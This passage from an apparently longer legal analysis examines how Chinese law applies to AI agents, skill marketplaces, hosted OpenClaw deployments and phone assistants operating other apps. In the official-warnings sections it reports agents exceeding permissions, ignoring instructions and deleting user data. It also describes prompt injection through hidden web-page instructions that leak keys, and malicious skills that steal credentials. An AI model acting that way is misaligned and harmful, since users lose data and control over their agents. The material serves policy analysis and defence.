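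Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 48 before the amended law took effect in January 2026) prohibits "any individual or organisation" from putting malicious programs into the electronic information they send or the application software they provide. A software download service that knows a user has broken this rule must stop serving that user, remove the material, keep records and report to the authorities. Because the duty depends on knowledge, the article doesn't require a marketplace to search for malware. But a Chinese marketplace that still offers a skill after CNCERT has listed it as harmful can hardly deny that it knew.

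The words "malicious program" again fit a text-only skill poorly, but other articles partly make up for this. Article 29 of the same law bans the supply of "programs or tools" made specifically for activities such as stealing data, and instructions that make an agent steal data can reasonably count as a tool. Article 49 requires network operators to remove information that the law forbids, in whatever form users publish it. It would cover a skill that helps a model produce instructions for making weapons, whether or not the skill counts as a program.

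The State Council's network data regulations fit third-party skills best. Article 40 covers "third-party products and services" that connect to a platform, so nobody has to decide whether a skill is an application. The platform has to set out the third party's data security duties in its rules or a contract, and urge it to manage data properly. If the third party harms users by handling data in breach of the law, the rules or the contract, it and the platform each bear "corresponding" liability, which leaves the platform's share to other laws. The article only concerns third parties that process data. It clearly covers a student whose skill sends invoices to a private server, but not one who only publishes instructions, because the user's own agent handles the invoices.

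### The author's status

Chinese AI rules assign duties mainly to providers and, for deep synthesis, to technical supporters. The developer of an ordinary skill is neither, and becomes a provider only if the skill calls a model that the developer runs.

Article 23 of the deep synthesis rules defines technical supporters as organisations or individuals that provide technical support for deep synthesis services. Taken literally, this could include anyone whose skill improves a generated picture. That would matter under Article 15, which requires a security assessment when providers or technical supporters offer "models, templates and other tools" that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. A skill that tells an agent how to clone a voice is quite close to a template, so its author may need an assessment. A skill that sorts invoices doesn't raise this concern, since no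 synthetic content reaches the public through it.

An author with no special status still has general duties. The ban on malicious programs applies to individuals. The Personal Information Protection Law also applies if the skill sends data to the author, because the law's exemption for private persons covers only personal and family affairs. An author who receives strangers' invoices showing names and tax numbers needs a legal basis for having that information and must tell users what happens to it.

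Writing a harmful skill in plain text gives little protection from criminal law. Article 285 punishes anyone who obtains data from another's computer system by breaking in or "by other technical means", if the circumstances are serious. The offence doesn't require a program. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which may be harder with prose, since an instruction to "back up all credentials" to a certain address could pass for bad advice. That defence would be weak for an attacker who had published hundreds of such skills under false names.

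### What the Implementation Opinions ask of marketplaces

In Geopolitechs' translation of the Opinions, point 9 calls for stronger security management of "extension tools", which clearly includes skills, and for a system of shared warnings about the agent supply chain. CNCERT's lists already serve some of that purpose. Point 13 says officials should guide distribution platforms to adopt "fair and reasonable platform rules, user agreements, and privacy policies" that define the rights and responsibilities of suppliers and users. Point 36 encourages agent software stores.

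Point 13 refers to platforms that distribute agents, and a skill is only part of an agent. The agencies probably meant to cover skills too, since point 9 covers add-ons and most users get agents and add-ons from the same companies. Point 13 calls for rules but doesn't set their minimum content. It doesn't require identity checks or scanning, or specify what a marketplace must do for users who installed a skill that it later removes.

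Xiaohongshu's upload rules, published on 10 June, the day after CNCERT's notice, are the clearest match so far. According to 财联社's *小红书发布Skill上传规范* (2026), the company asks authors to describe a skill's function truthfully, state which permissions it needs and why, and request no others. The code must be transparent and free of hidden behaviour and back doors, and authors may not copy other people's skills. Xiaohongshu will remove skills that break the rules and, in serious cases, restrict their authors.

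These rules suit skills better than the app provisions do. A reviewer can compare a skill's stated permissions with its instructions, even if the skill is all text, and any difference is a reason to reject it. SkillSpector uses the same idea on ClawHub. But the rules as 财联社 summarises them mainly bind authors. The company itself commits to keep improving its ability to identify risks, which gives users nothing definite to rely on if a skill steals their passwords. The ban on copying would also have excluded the skills SkillHub started with.

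### Case B

The student who uploads the invoice skill has no special status under the AI rules. Since liability for an honest mistake depends on fault, the student's best protection is a clear statement of what the skill does and what could go wrong. If the skill sends invoices to the student's server, data protection law also applies. If the student wrote the skill to steal, the Cybersecurity Law and the criminal law apply, whether the skill contains code or only text.

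A Chinese marketplace should treat itself as an app distribution platform, even though it is arguable whether the definition covers it. It should file with the provincial cyberspace office within 30 days of launch, verify the student's identity, review the skill and its updates, publish rules and remove skills it knows to be malicious. These steps are a small burden for a large company. Relying on the stricter reading of "software" would save it some paperwork but leave it in a weak position after an incident, because Article 40 of the network data regulations applies anyway.

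Users who suffer a loss can also sue the marketplace. Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes a network service provider jointly liable with the wrongdoer if it knew or should have known of the wrong and failed to take necessary measures. For skills, liability will depend largely on whether an automated warning is enough to establish that knowledge. Of the ClawHub skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 82 percent were flagged by only one. Treating every flag as knowledge would expose a marketplace to liability for half its skills, while disregarding all flags would make scanning pointless. A malicious rating, an entry on a CNCERT list or a documented complaint should be enough to require removal, while a single advisory should at least require a warning that users see before they install.

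SkillPay gives buyers of paid skills more protection. Under the E-Commerce Law, anyone who runs a marketplace where others sell goods or services is a platform operator and must verify the sellers. Under Article 44 of the consumer protection law, a buyer can claim directly from a platform that can't supply the seller's real name, address and contact details, though this right may not extend to a skill bought for work. Tencent therefore has a financial reason to identify who wrote paid skills that it doesn't have for free ones.

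The CAC can do little to a foreign marketplace such as ClawHub beyond having it blocked, and a Chinese user who won a judgment against it would have trouble collecting. Blocking it would push users towards mirrors run by companies the CAC can hold responsible. The skills would remain available there, since a mirror keeps its own copies. To be safe, a mirror's operator must delete every skill that ClawHub removes as promptly as it copies new ones, and should check the copies itself, because under Chinese law the operator, not ClawHub, is the distributor.

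## What security duties apply to hosted and self-run agents?

The Cybersecurity Law imposes duties on companies that host agents and on companies that supply agents for users to install. It offers little protection to a family that runs free foreign software on its own laptop (case C), because its duties fall mainly on businesses and that case may not involve one. Since February 2026, ministries and technical bodies have issued warnings and guides on OpenClaw, but none of these is binding.

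### Operators and suppliers

According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the national legislature adopted a 14-article amendment to the law in October 2025. The amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raises fines, extends the law's reach abroad and adds an article on AI.

Most of the duties fall on "network operators". In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation, Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. Network operators are the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the operator to be a business. It covers Tencent Cloud, a company with an office network and, read literally, a family with two laptops and a router.

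Article 24 puts separate duties on suppliers of "network products and services". The law does not define a network product, but in the 2021 rules on product vulnerabilities, issued jointly by MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry, the term includes both hardware and software. NetEase is therefore a supplier when people download LobsterAI, even if the program runs only on their own computers. Baidu's DuClaw is a network service, so Baidu is both its supplier and the operator of the servers behind it.

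### Graded protection

Article 23 requires operators to protect their networks under a police-supervised grading scheme, which ranks systems from 1 to 5 by the harm a successful attack would do. An attack on a rank 1 system would harm individuals or organisations but not social order or national security. At rank 2, it would severely harm individuals or organisations or threaten social order, and from rank 3 it could threaten national security. Operators must file systems ranked 2 or higher with the police. A platform that holds the mailboxes and passwords of many thousands of users would be very unlikely to qualify for rank 1.

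Operators must name a person responsible for security, defend against viruses and intrusions, monitor the network, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also back up important data and use encryption. One stated aim is to keep data from being "leaked, stolen, or tampered with".

This wording fits an outside attack better than a mistake by the user's own agent. The consultant whose agent erased thirty client reports could point to Article 76, which defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include preventing accidents and keeping data available. The provider would reply that its network worked normally and carried out a command from software the consultant had authorised. The provider probably has the better argument when the agent misjudges a single deletion. But if a faulty update made the agent erase thousands of customers' folders, most people would call that an accident on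 the provider's network.

The other duties would help the consultant only a little. Network logs usually record logins and connections, so they might show that the agent's process deleted the files, but not what input the model had received or why it chose to delete them. The backup duty would rarely cover client reports because it applies to "important data", which in later Chinese data law means data that could endanger national security or the public interest.

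### Vulnerabilities and incidents

A supplier that discovers a security defect, vulnerability or other risk must immediately take remedial measures, promptly inform users and report to the authorities. The 2021 rules give it two days to report a vulnerability to MIIT's database, which MIIT also used for its OpenClaw warnings. Under the same rules, researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before the supplier has a fix, and may not pass an undisclosed one to any foreign organisation or person except the supplier. A Chinese researcher who finds a vulnerability in OpenClaw may therefore report it to the project. AI Safety in China reports that researchers from CAICT and two universities have disclosed an OpenClaw vulnerability and produced a patch.

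These duties are easy to apply to a program that accepts connections from strangers by default, but much harder to apply to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Language models can't reliably separate what they are reading from the instructions they should follow, so no patch removes the problem. The phrase "other risks" in Article 24 is broad enough to cover prompt injection, but reporting a weakness that every agent shares would give the authorities no useful information. It would make more sense to require reports of specific routes of attack, such as a setting that lets an agent send files to an unknown address without asking, but no published rule makes this distinction.

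Operators must also have an emergency plan and report security incidents. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, an ordinary operator has four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace office of an incident that is at least "relatively major". Such incidents include a leak of more than one million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. The consultant's loss of 40,000 yuan is far below the loss threshold, but losses from a malicious update to a popular agent could easily exceed it.

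### The fines and the article on AI

Article 61 sets the fines for operators that neglect graded protection or incident response:

| Situation | Company, in yuan | Person responsible, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Breach without further consequences | Optional, 10,000 to 50,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
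| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

Article 62 is more lenient with suppliers. The authorities first order a correction and issue a warning, and they can fine the supplier only if it refuses to comply or harm results. The two highest penalty levels apply to suppliers that install malicious programs or fail to remedy a vulnerability.

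方禹's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a commentary on the Cybersecurity Law amendment, notes that large data leaks are a new category of violation and that the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure used to be 1 million yuan. For a consumer agent, 2 million yuan (about $294,000) is a more realistic maximum than 10 million, because the higher figure applies to exceptionally severe consequences and the law's example of these concerns critical infrastructure. If the leak contains personal data, the Personal Information Protection Law allows far larger fines.

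Article 20, the new article on AI, adds no duties for companies. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and "security supervision". The chapter on penalties doesn't mention it. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), legislators added it after some legislators, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to AI. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) interprets it as part of a move away from a single AI law, which had stalled, towards a more flexible framework. For now, Article 20 mainly gives ministries a provision to cite when they write more specific rules.

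### A host, a developer and a home user

A cloud company that offers OpenClaw with one click is the operator of its cloud. The customer who rents the server is also an operator, responsible for what runs on it, because the national grading standard treats the cloud platform and the customer's system as separate objects, each with its own responsible party.

Tencent Cloud's help article *腾讯云轻量应用服务器部署 OpenClaw* leaves customers to secure their own servers. It acknowledges that few people do so after a one-click installation, which leaves the server open to attackers. It explains how to restrict the login port and OpenClaw's control page to a single internet address and how to replace passwords with keys. A professional administrator would expect to do this work, but someone who queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help with installation is unlikely to manage it.

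Article 24 provides a better argument against the host. The template is the host's own service, since the host chose the version of OpenClaw and the default settings. If those settings leave the control page open to the internet, the host must fix the defect, and a help article doesn't transfer that duty to the customer. The host could reply that OpenClaw is other people's software, supplied like a rented operating system. This is a fair defence for an unknown flaw in OpenClaw's code, but not for settings the host selected. The defence also weakens once the host knows of the flaw, and no large host could claim ignorance after the official warnings of February and March.

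Hosts have also issued warnings. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* tells customers that attackers can exploit configuration errors or malicious plug-ins to steal credentials or take over the server. This warning helps meet the duty to inform users, but the host has also taken "remedial measures" only if it has corrected the template and the servers already running from it.

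The developer of an agent that users install has no server to protect, except any that relay messages or updates. It has a supplier's duties, including maintaining security for any period that the rules prescribe or the parties have agreed. The security duty could matter as companies abandon products. The law itself sets no minimum period, so Tencent may close QClaw as planned unless it promised users a longer one. If an agent collects user information, its developer must also tell users and obtain their consent.

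If a family that runs its own agent is a network operator, it should appoint a security officer and keep six months of logs. The law has no exemption for networks that individuals and families set up for their own use, but the police ministry's 2018 draft regulations on graded protection excluded them, and officials seem unlikely to take a different view. In practice, the family's obligations are the general ones, such as not breaking into other people's systems or knowingly helping someone who does.

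The division of duties is unclear. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, called for rules that separate responsibility for developing, deploying and operating agents in a speech covered by Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). He also called for graded management of high-risk agents and a system for evaluating and certifying them.

### The warnings and guides on OpenClaw

Article 56 lets provincial and higher authorities warn the public when the risk of security incidents rises, and several bodies warned about OpenClaw within seven weeks. MIIT's vulnerability database issued the first warning on 5 February. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* reports that the ministry had found people running the agent with inadequate security settings. The ministry asked organisations to check which installations were reachable from the internet and to strengthen identity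 checks and access controls, but it did not ban the agent.

CNCERT followed on 10 March with an alert that listed four risks. As Liao and Chen describe them, hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak the user's keys, the agent could misunderstand an order and delete important information, some plug-ins were malicious, and the software had known vulnerabilities. Misunderstanding an order involves no attacker, so CNCERT was treating the agent's own mistakes as a security problem, which the Cybersecurity Law does not clearly do.

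On 13 March a centre under the police ministry gave more detail about OpenClaw's default settings. It found that many installations accepted connections from any address without authentication, and that OpenClaw might store access keys and chat records as plain text (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). It also warned that an agent could exceed its permissions, ignore instructions and delete data.

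About a week after CNCERT's alert, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to AI Safety in China, the manual warns that people could use OpenClaw to spread misinformation, which is a concern about content rather than the user's files. The manual's title passed one million views on Xiaohongshu, so it probably reached people who don't read vulnerability databases.

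The most practical document is a four-part guide for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, which CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China issued on 22 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026) dates a CNCERT advisory on the same subject to 17 April. Chinese media had already covered the guide in March, so the April entry may be a republication or a separate notice.

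According to 证券时报, the guide offers ordinary users three ways to run OpenClaw: on an old computer cleared of personal data, in a virtual machine or container (a walled-off environment inside a computer), or on a cloud server that they reach remotely. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) adds that users should keep the agent updated and should not run it with administrator rights or let it handle private or sensitive data. The guide recommends that cloud providers carry out security assessments, strengthen the default protection of their servers, build in security tools, and better protect data and the software supply chain.

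The guide's advice to users is sound, but following it removes much of the reason for having a personal agent, because an agent without private data can't sort a mailbox or file invoices. Many users will ignore the advice on private data.

TC260 published a draft practice guide for OpenClaw-type agents on 31 March. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* says it sets out security requirements for deployment and use. According to AI Safety in China, the draft covers installation, configuration, use, removal and the choice of a cloud environment. Covering removal is sensible because an agent that someone stops using may still hold working passwords. The consultation closed on 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) still lists the draft as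 "processing consultation", and TC260 does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### Cloud providers as the point of control

The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body that works closely with CAICT, has focused on the hosts. AI Safety in China reports that the alliance treats cloud providers as the main point of leverage, collects their best practices and runs security tests on cloud platforms that deploy OpenClaw. In early February, before most of the official warnings, the alliance also led a set of agent safety commitments that 13 Chinese companies signed.

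Starting with the hosts makes sense mostly for practical reasons. A few companies rent out most of the servers, hold licences from MIIT and have customers' contact details. A change to one template protects everyone who uses it afterwards. Hosts can also close a port from outside the server, isolate an infected machine and take regular snapshots, which are copies that customers can use to restore deleted files.

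Internet exposure is also mainly a problem for agents on rented servers, because a cloud server usually has its own public address, while home routers normally block incoming connections. 上海建桥学院's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a Shanghai university's notice to its members, explains that older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any address, and cites a monitoring count of more than 340,000 exposed installations worldwide. Closing the exposed ports falls to the hosts and to organisations that run their own networks.

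The alliance has apparently not published results of its tests on cloud platforms. The closest published evidence comes from CAICT, whose first results of 2026 cover agents that run on users' devices. AI Safety in China summarises the results as showing that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT publishes such results without naming the products, so they help regulators more than buyers. The results also suggest that controls written for chatbots have worked better on agents' text than on their actions.

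A host can secure the server but can't judge whether an order to delete a folder is what the customer wanted. It could find out more by reading customers' files and prompts, but the harm to privacy would outweigh the gain in security. Hosts also earn money from each new installation, which gives them a reason to avoid safer defaults that slow installation. Snapshots avoid most of these difficulties because they let a host undo an agent's actions without understanding them. A binding rule on templates could reasonably start by requiring snapshots and closed ports.

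### What remains uncovered in case C

In case C, the company that supplies the model must secure its own service, but it has no duty under the Cybersecurity Law for the commands the family's software carries out. The OpenClaw project is abroad, and although Article 77 lets China pursue foreigners who endanger its cybersecurity and, in severe cases, freeze their assets, publishing free software with unintentional flaws hardly counts as endangering it. So nobody in China has to fix a flaw, tell the family about it or keep a copy of the family's photographs.

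The gap is narrower when a Chinese company helps with the installation. Liao and Chen report that Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax offered one-click installation and configuration of OpenClaw on users' devices. A company that supplies such an installer is providing a network product or service, so Article 24 should apply to it. Article 24 is harder to apply to the freelancers who install OpenClaw at customers' homes. A freelancer who plants a back door breaks the law whatever their status, but one who merely leaves the agent with administrator rights is probably answerable only to the customer, for poor work. The Shanghai university's notice warns that a stranger paid to set up the agent may turn out to be a thief.

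MIIT's November notice on pre-installed agents would help a family that buys a phone with an agent already on it, but it does not cover a program the family later adds to a laptop. The notice focuses on permissions and data security, according to 极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), an article that promotes a security vendor.

Warnings and network-level measures make up for some of this, depending on the risk:

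| Risk on the family's laptop | What a warning can do | What a network measure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers connect to the agent | Prompt the user to change the setting | Block the port, though most home routers already do |
| A web page contains hidden instructions | Little, because the user can't see them | Block known pages, but not new ones |
| The agent misreads an order and deletes files | Persuade the user to keep backups | Nothing |
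| An old version has a known flaw | Prompt an update | Block some attacks |
| An installer plants a back door | Discourage hiring strangers | Cut off known control servers |

Network measures work best where one organisation runs the network and knows its users. For example, in *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, 中国科学院大学 told its members to check whether OpenClaw's port was visible on the campus network, turn on authentication with a random token of at least 32 characters, run the agent from an account with limited permissions, and replace any keys stored in plain text. A broadband company could block the same port for its customers, but it has no IT office to help households fix their computers.

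The state's stronger network powers are poorly suited to dealing with buggy agents. Article 52 lets the authorities block information from abroad that Chinese law prohibits, which does not cover a useful program with a bug. Article 60 allows temporary limits on communications in particular regions, but only with the State Council's approval and for reasons such as national security. Article 58 lets officials summon the head of a network operator and demand corrections, which helps when a company hosts the agent but not when a household runs its own.

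In July, MIIT's platform warned of a security risk in Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, according to 动静新闻's *工信部发布提示：美国AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全风险隐患* (2026). Versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a mechanism that identified Chinese users and sent their location and proxy details to a remote server. Experts advised people to avoid those versions. A Chinese supplier would have needed consent to collect this data and could have been ordered to correct the problem, but for a foreign program on a private computer, the remedy was advice to users.

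The case for leaving the family alone is that anyone may install flawed free software, the loss usually falls on the person who chose it, and a rule for home users would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. Other governments also rely on advice for home users. 极客网 mentions guidance that Singapore issued in November, which tells people to give personal agents as few permissions as possible and to beware of hidden instructions in web pages and emails. But the argument is weaker when attackers take over the laptop and use it against others, and it doesn't excuse the businesses that profit from the installation.

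The company that bills the family for a model has the family's contact details and often knows which software is calling the model. Requiring it to pass on serious security warnings to such customers would cost little and would not involve inspecting private computers. Warnings would not restore deleted photographs, so a family that runs its own agent still needs its own backups.

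## May an agent operate other companies' apps?

Chinese law has no general ban on agents operating other companies' apps, for example to book a taxi or answer a message, though the app's owner may object. The agent's provider needs a legal basis for handling the personal information on the screen, and it may not bypass another company's technical barriers to take its data. Since November 2026, MIIT has also wanted app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps.

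### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, released a preview of its phone assistant on 1 December 2025. It ran on ZTE's Nubia M153, which cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), according to Pandaily's *Doubao Phone Assistant Technical Preview Debuts as First True System-Level AI* (2025). The companies marketed the phone as an engineering prototype for developers and industry professionals, and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, reports that it sold out on the first day.

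The user asked the phone aloud to do something, such as book a restaurant. At each step, the phone sent a screenshot to ByteDance's servers, a model there chose the next tap, and the phone made it.

Android normally stops one app from pressing buttons in another. ZTE lifted this restriction for the assistant by giving it the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which Android reserves for software that the phone's maker has signed. This permission covers only taps, and reading the screen takes other system permissions, though press accounts usually attribute both abilities to INJECT_EVENTS. An app receives the assistant's taps as if a finger had made them, so ByteDance needed no cooperation from the companies whose apps the assistant operated.

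Within two days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. Taobao and Alipay blocked it too. According to Sacks, the banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect.

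WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing risk controls. This is plausible because fraudsters also automate taps, so a security system has reason to look for them. But a few weeks earlier, WeChat users had reported that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls, so ByteDance may not have been the first rival whose assistant WeChat restricted.

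Doubao's team replied that no hacking was involved, that users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, and that it would not make payments or verify identity for them. By 19 December ByteDance had also restricted the assistant in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). The danger in finance is theft, while the concern in rewards and gaming is more about fairness, since software can collect coupons or play a game all night.

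ZTE and ByteDance then prepared a commercial model, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, for launch on 16 September 2026. TechNode dates the phone's network access approval to 1 September, while Yicai's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* puts it in late August and describes it as the first for an AI agent phone. Three Honor phones and one from a subsidiary of the model developer StepFun received approval on 29 September.

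The new phone still reads the screen and imitates a user's taps, according to The Standard's *ZTE's Nubia to launch world's first AI agent smartphone next week* (2026). The newspaper lists payments among the tasks the phone can perform on instruction. That goes beyond what Doubao's team promised in December, unless the user still approves each payment. MIIT's approval does not require WeChat or a bank to let the assistant operate their apps.

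### Personal information on the screen

An industry expert whom Sacks cites says that ByteDance processes the uploaded images without storing them or training models on them. The assistant saves preferences, such as iced coffee without sugar, only on the phone and only if the user turns on a memory function. These limits are useful, but the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to ByteDance, because Article 4 counts collecting, using and transmitting information as handling it, even if the company stores nothing.

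ByteDance therefore needs a legal basis. For an ordinary order, it can rely on the user's consent or on the need to perform its contract with the user. Sensitive information, which under Article 28 includes financial accounts, medical records and a person's movements, requires separate consent. Separate consent means agreeing to that particular use, so accepting a long privacy policy with one tick is not enough.

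Screen-reading makes separate consent very hard to obtain. An agent that orders a taxi through an interface the taxi company provides receives the fields it asked for, such as the price and waiting time, but an agent that reads the screen receives everything on it, including a message from a clinic that appears while the taxi app is open. ByteDance can't ask for separate consent to read the clinic's message because it doesn't know the message is coming.

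The practical alternative is to ask for consent to everything at the start, but Article 14 requires informed consent, and a user who agrees to "screen content" may not realise what that includes. One user posted a video showing that a bank balance visible on the phone also appeared on other devices logged into Doubao. The user had presumably agreed to the assistant, but was plainly surprised at where the balance appeared.

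Article 6 poses a further problem because it requires companies to state why they collect information and to collect no more than that purpose requires. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks quotes, argues that providers can't determine the final purpose in advance when an agent chooses its own steps. Wang proposes letting users adjust their consent as the task develops, but warns that constant pop-ups annoy people and become ineffective. Letting users exclude whole apps, such as their bank's and their hospital's, would interrupt them far less.

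Other people's information is a harder problem. A friend who writes to the user about a divorce hasn't agreed to anything and has no contract with ByteDance. The law's exemption for personal and family affairs lets the user read the message and even show it to someone, but it doesn't cover a company that receives an image of it.

Article 24 of the 2025 network data regulations gives providers a partial solution. It requires companies to delete or anonymise personal information that automated collection unavoidably gathered without consent. A provider that discards each image once the step is complete comes close to complying. But if it could have used the taxi company's interface instead, it will struggle to argue that collecting the friend's message was unavoidable.

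Some proposals would avoid the upload by keeping the contents of chats and photo albums on the device. This would fit the law better than any consent form, but a phone can run only a smaller model than a data centre can. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, sees a wider danger in a single agent receiving information that used to be spread across many apps.

### Permissions

Agents can enter an app in three main ways, and they differ in who gives permission.

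| Route | Who opens it | What the agent receives | What the app's owner controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's own interface | The app's owner | The data it requests | Each function, which the owner can withdraw |
| Accessibility service | The user, in the phone's settings | Text and buttons in most apps | Little, though the app can detect the service |
| System permission | The phone's maker | The whole screen, plus control of touch | Very little, because the taps look like the user's |

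Accessibility services help people with disabilities use a phone, for example by reading the screen aloud. Researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested six phones and found that agents used these services to read private content and operate apps without notifying users. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the service off after the task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on afterwards. Leaving it on is the easiest of these practices to condemn under existing law, because the agent needs no access once the taxi is on its way.

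When Sacks wrote in March 2026, no rule prevented phone makers from granting system permissions to an agent, and ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo and Vivo, among others. Samsung has been more cautious. The agent on its Galaxy S26 phones works mainly through interfaces that 200 leading apps have opened to it, with a screen-reading method in development as a fallback. This approach depends on app companies' cooperation, which is uneven in China. The map app Gaode supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, while Meituan, which sells meals and tickets, does not.

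### Competition law

The platforms also had commercial reasons to keep the assistant out. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest noodles skips the app's advertisements and recommendations, and the company that runs the agent learns what the customer wanted. Sang Jitao, the professor who commented on the Anthropomorphic Measures, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Amazon makes a related complaint in its American suit against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users.

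Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, prohibits a business from circumventing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. This would cover an agent that disguised itself to escape WeChat's logouts, but an agent that only reads a page its user has lawfully opened has a much better defence. App owners could also cite judgments against browsers that strip advertisements from video sites, because an agent that ignores advertisements has a similar effect on revenue.

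The same article forbids businesses from maliciously making their products incompatible with someone else's. ByteDance could invoke this rule against Tencent, but it would have to show malice, and Tencent could readily answer that it logs out suspicious devices to prevent fraud. ByteDance's argument would be stronger if Tencent let its own assistant perform the actions it blocked in others. Article 18 of the network data regulations also fits agents well. It requires anyone who uses automated tools to access data to assess the effect on the service concerned, and forbids breaking into or disrupting others' networks.

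The Anti-Monopoly Law goes further, because it can prohibit a dominant company from refusing to deal without a valid reason. But a rival would have to prove dominance, and in 2014 the Supreme People's Court held that Tencent did not dominate instant messaging. Much has changed since, though the rival would have to persuade a court of that. Some Chinese commentators would instead apply antitrust law to the agents, treating them as gatekeepers. Under that approach, ByteDance's agent Doubao could not steer shoppers to the store inside Douyin, which ByteDance also owns.

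### Double authorisation

One answer is to require double authorisation, from both the user and the app's owner. On the day the Doubao phone came out, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, an industry body, published voluntary guidelines against agents imitating users to bypass an app's verification measures. Lv and colleagues report that a working system of double authorisation will take time to build.

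In such a system, the user would first allow the agent to perform a specific task in a particular app, such as ordering food up to a certain price. The app's owner would separately confirm that it accepts this agent for this function. The agent would need some proof of identity that the app could check, because otherwise a fraudster could pass off another program as Doubao.

The Beijing Intellectual Property Court applied a similar idea in 2016, in a dispute over the networking app Maimai taking data about users of Weibo, a microblog. It held that a third party needs the platform's permission, and that users must give their consent to both the platform and the third party. The comparison isn't exact, because Maimai collected data on many people for its own service, while a phone agent acts for one person who is already logged in.

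The objection to the second permission starts from that difference. It holds that the user's instruction is enough, just as a friend who orders dinner on the user's phone doesn't need the delivery company's consent. But an agent may operate a million accounts at once, and an error could empty many of them in one afternoon. A bank also has to answer to regulators for the security of its customers' money. These are good reasons for the bank to have a say over transfers.

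The app owner's objections are much weaker where the agent only reads the user's own records. Article 45 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people have their personal information transferred to a company of their choice, subject to conditions. It would be odd if a user could have their order history sent to a rival service but the app's owner could forbid the user's agent to read it.

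### The notice of 6 November 2026

MIIT's notice applies to telecom devices with a preinstalled agent, such as phones, tablets and wearables. Its basic requirements cover these devices from development to daily use.

| Stage | Main requirement | Mainly addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Verify that the agent works with the device and operating system | Agent developers |
| Network access testing | Test the agent on the device and assess fraud risks | Phone makers |
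| Upgrades | Submit the upgrade plan to review before release | Companies that push upgrades |
| Distribution | Declare whether agents may call an app, and offer only compatible agents | App developers and stores |

Agent developers must also publish the list of compatible devices on the product's settings page, according to 上海证券报's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026). Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) adds that the adaptation work covers the use of permissions, communication functions, data security, users' rights and the execution of tasks. MIIT can therefore examine screen-reading and system permissions before a phone goes on sale, but the notice as reported bans neither.

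The passages on network access are the most specific, and 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reproduces them at length. Testers must verify the agent's adaptation against the relevant standards, and the device must undergo a fraud-risk assessment and an advance evaluation of its anti-fraud capability. Fraud is a concern because a swindler who now talks a victim through a bank transfer could instead persuade them to give the agent a single order. The 2022 law against telecom and online fraud already requires telecom companies, banks and internet services to assess new services for fraud risks, but it does not name phone makers.

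Agents used on these devices "should" carry a unique identity code, with reference to the national standards on agent interconnection. This links the voluntary standards of June to a licensing procedure, at least for phones. 上海证券报 expects the codes to make an agent's behaviour traceable and clarify who is responsible. That works only if the agent presents its code to the app, and a simulated tap carries no code. The codes therefore suit agents that call an app through an interface much better than agents that press its buttons.

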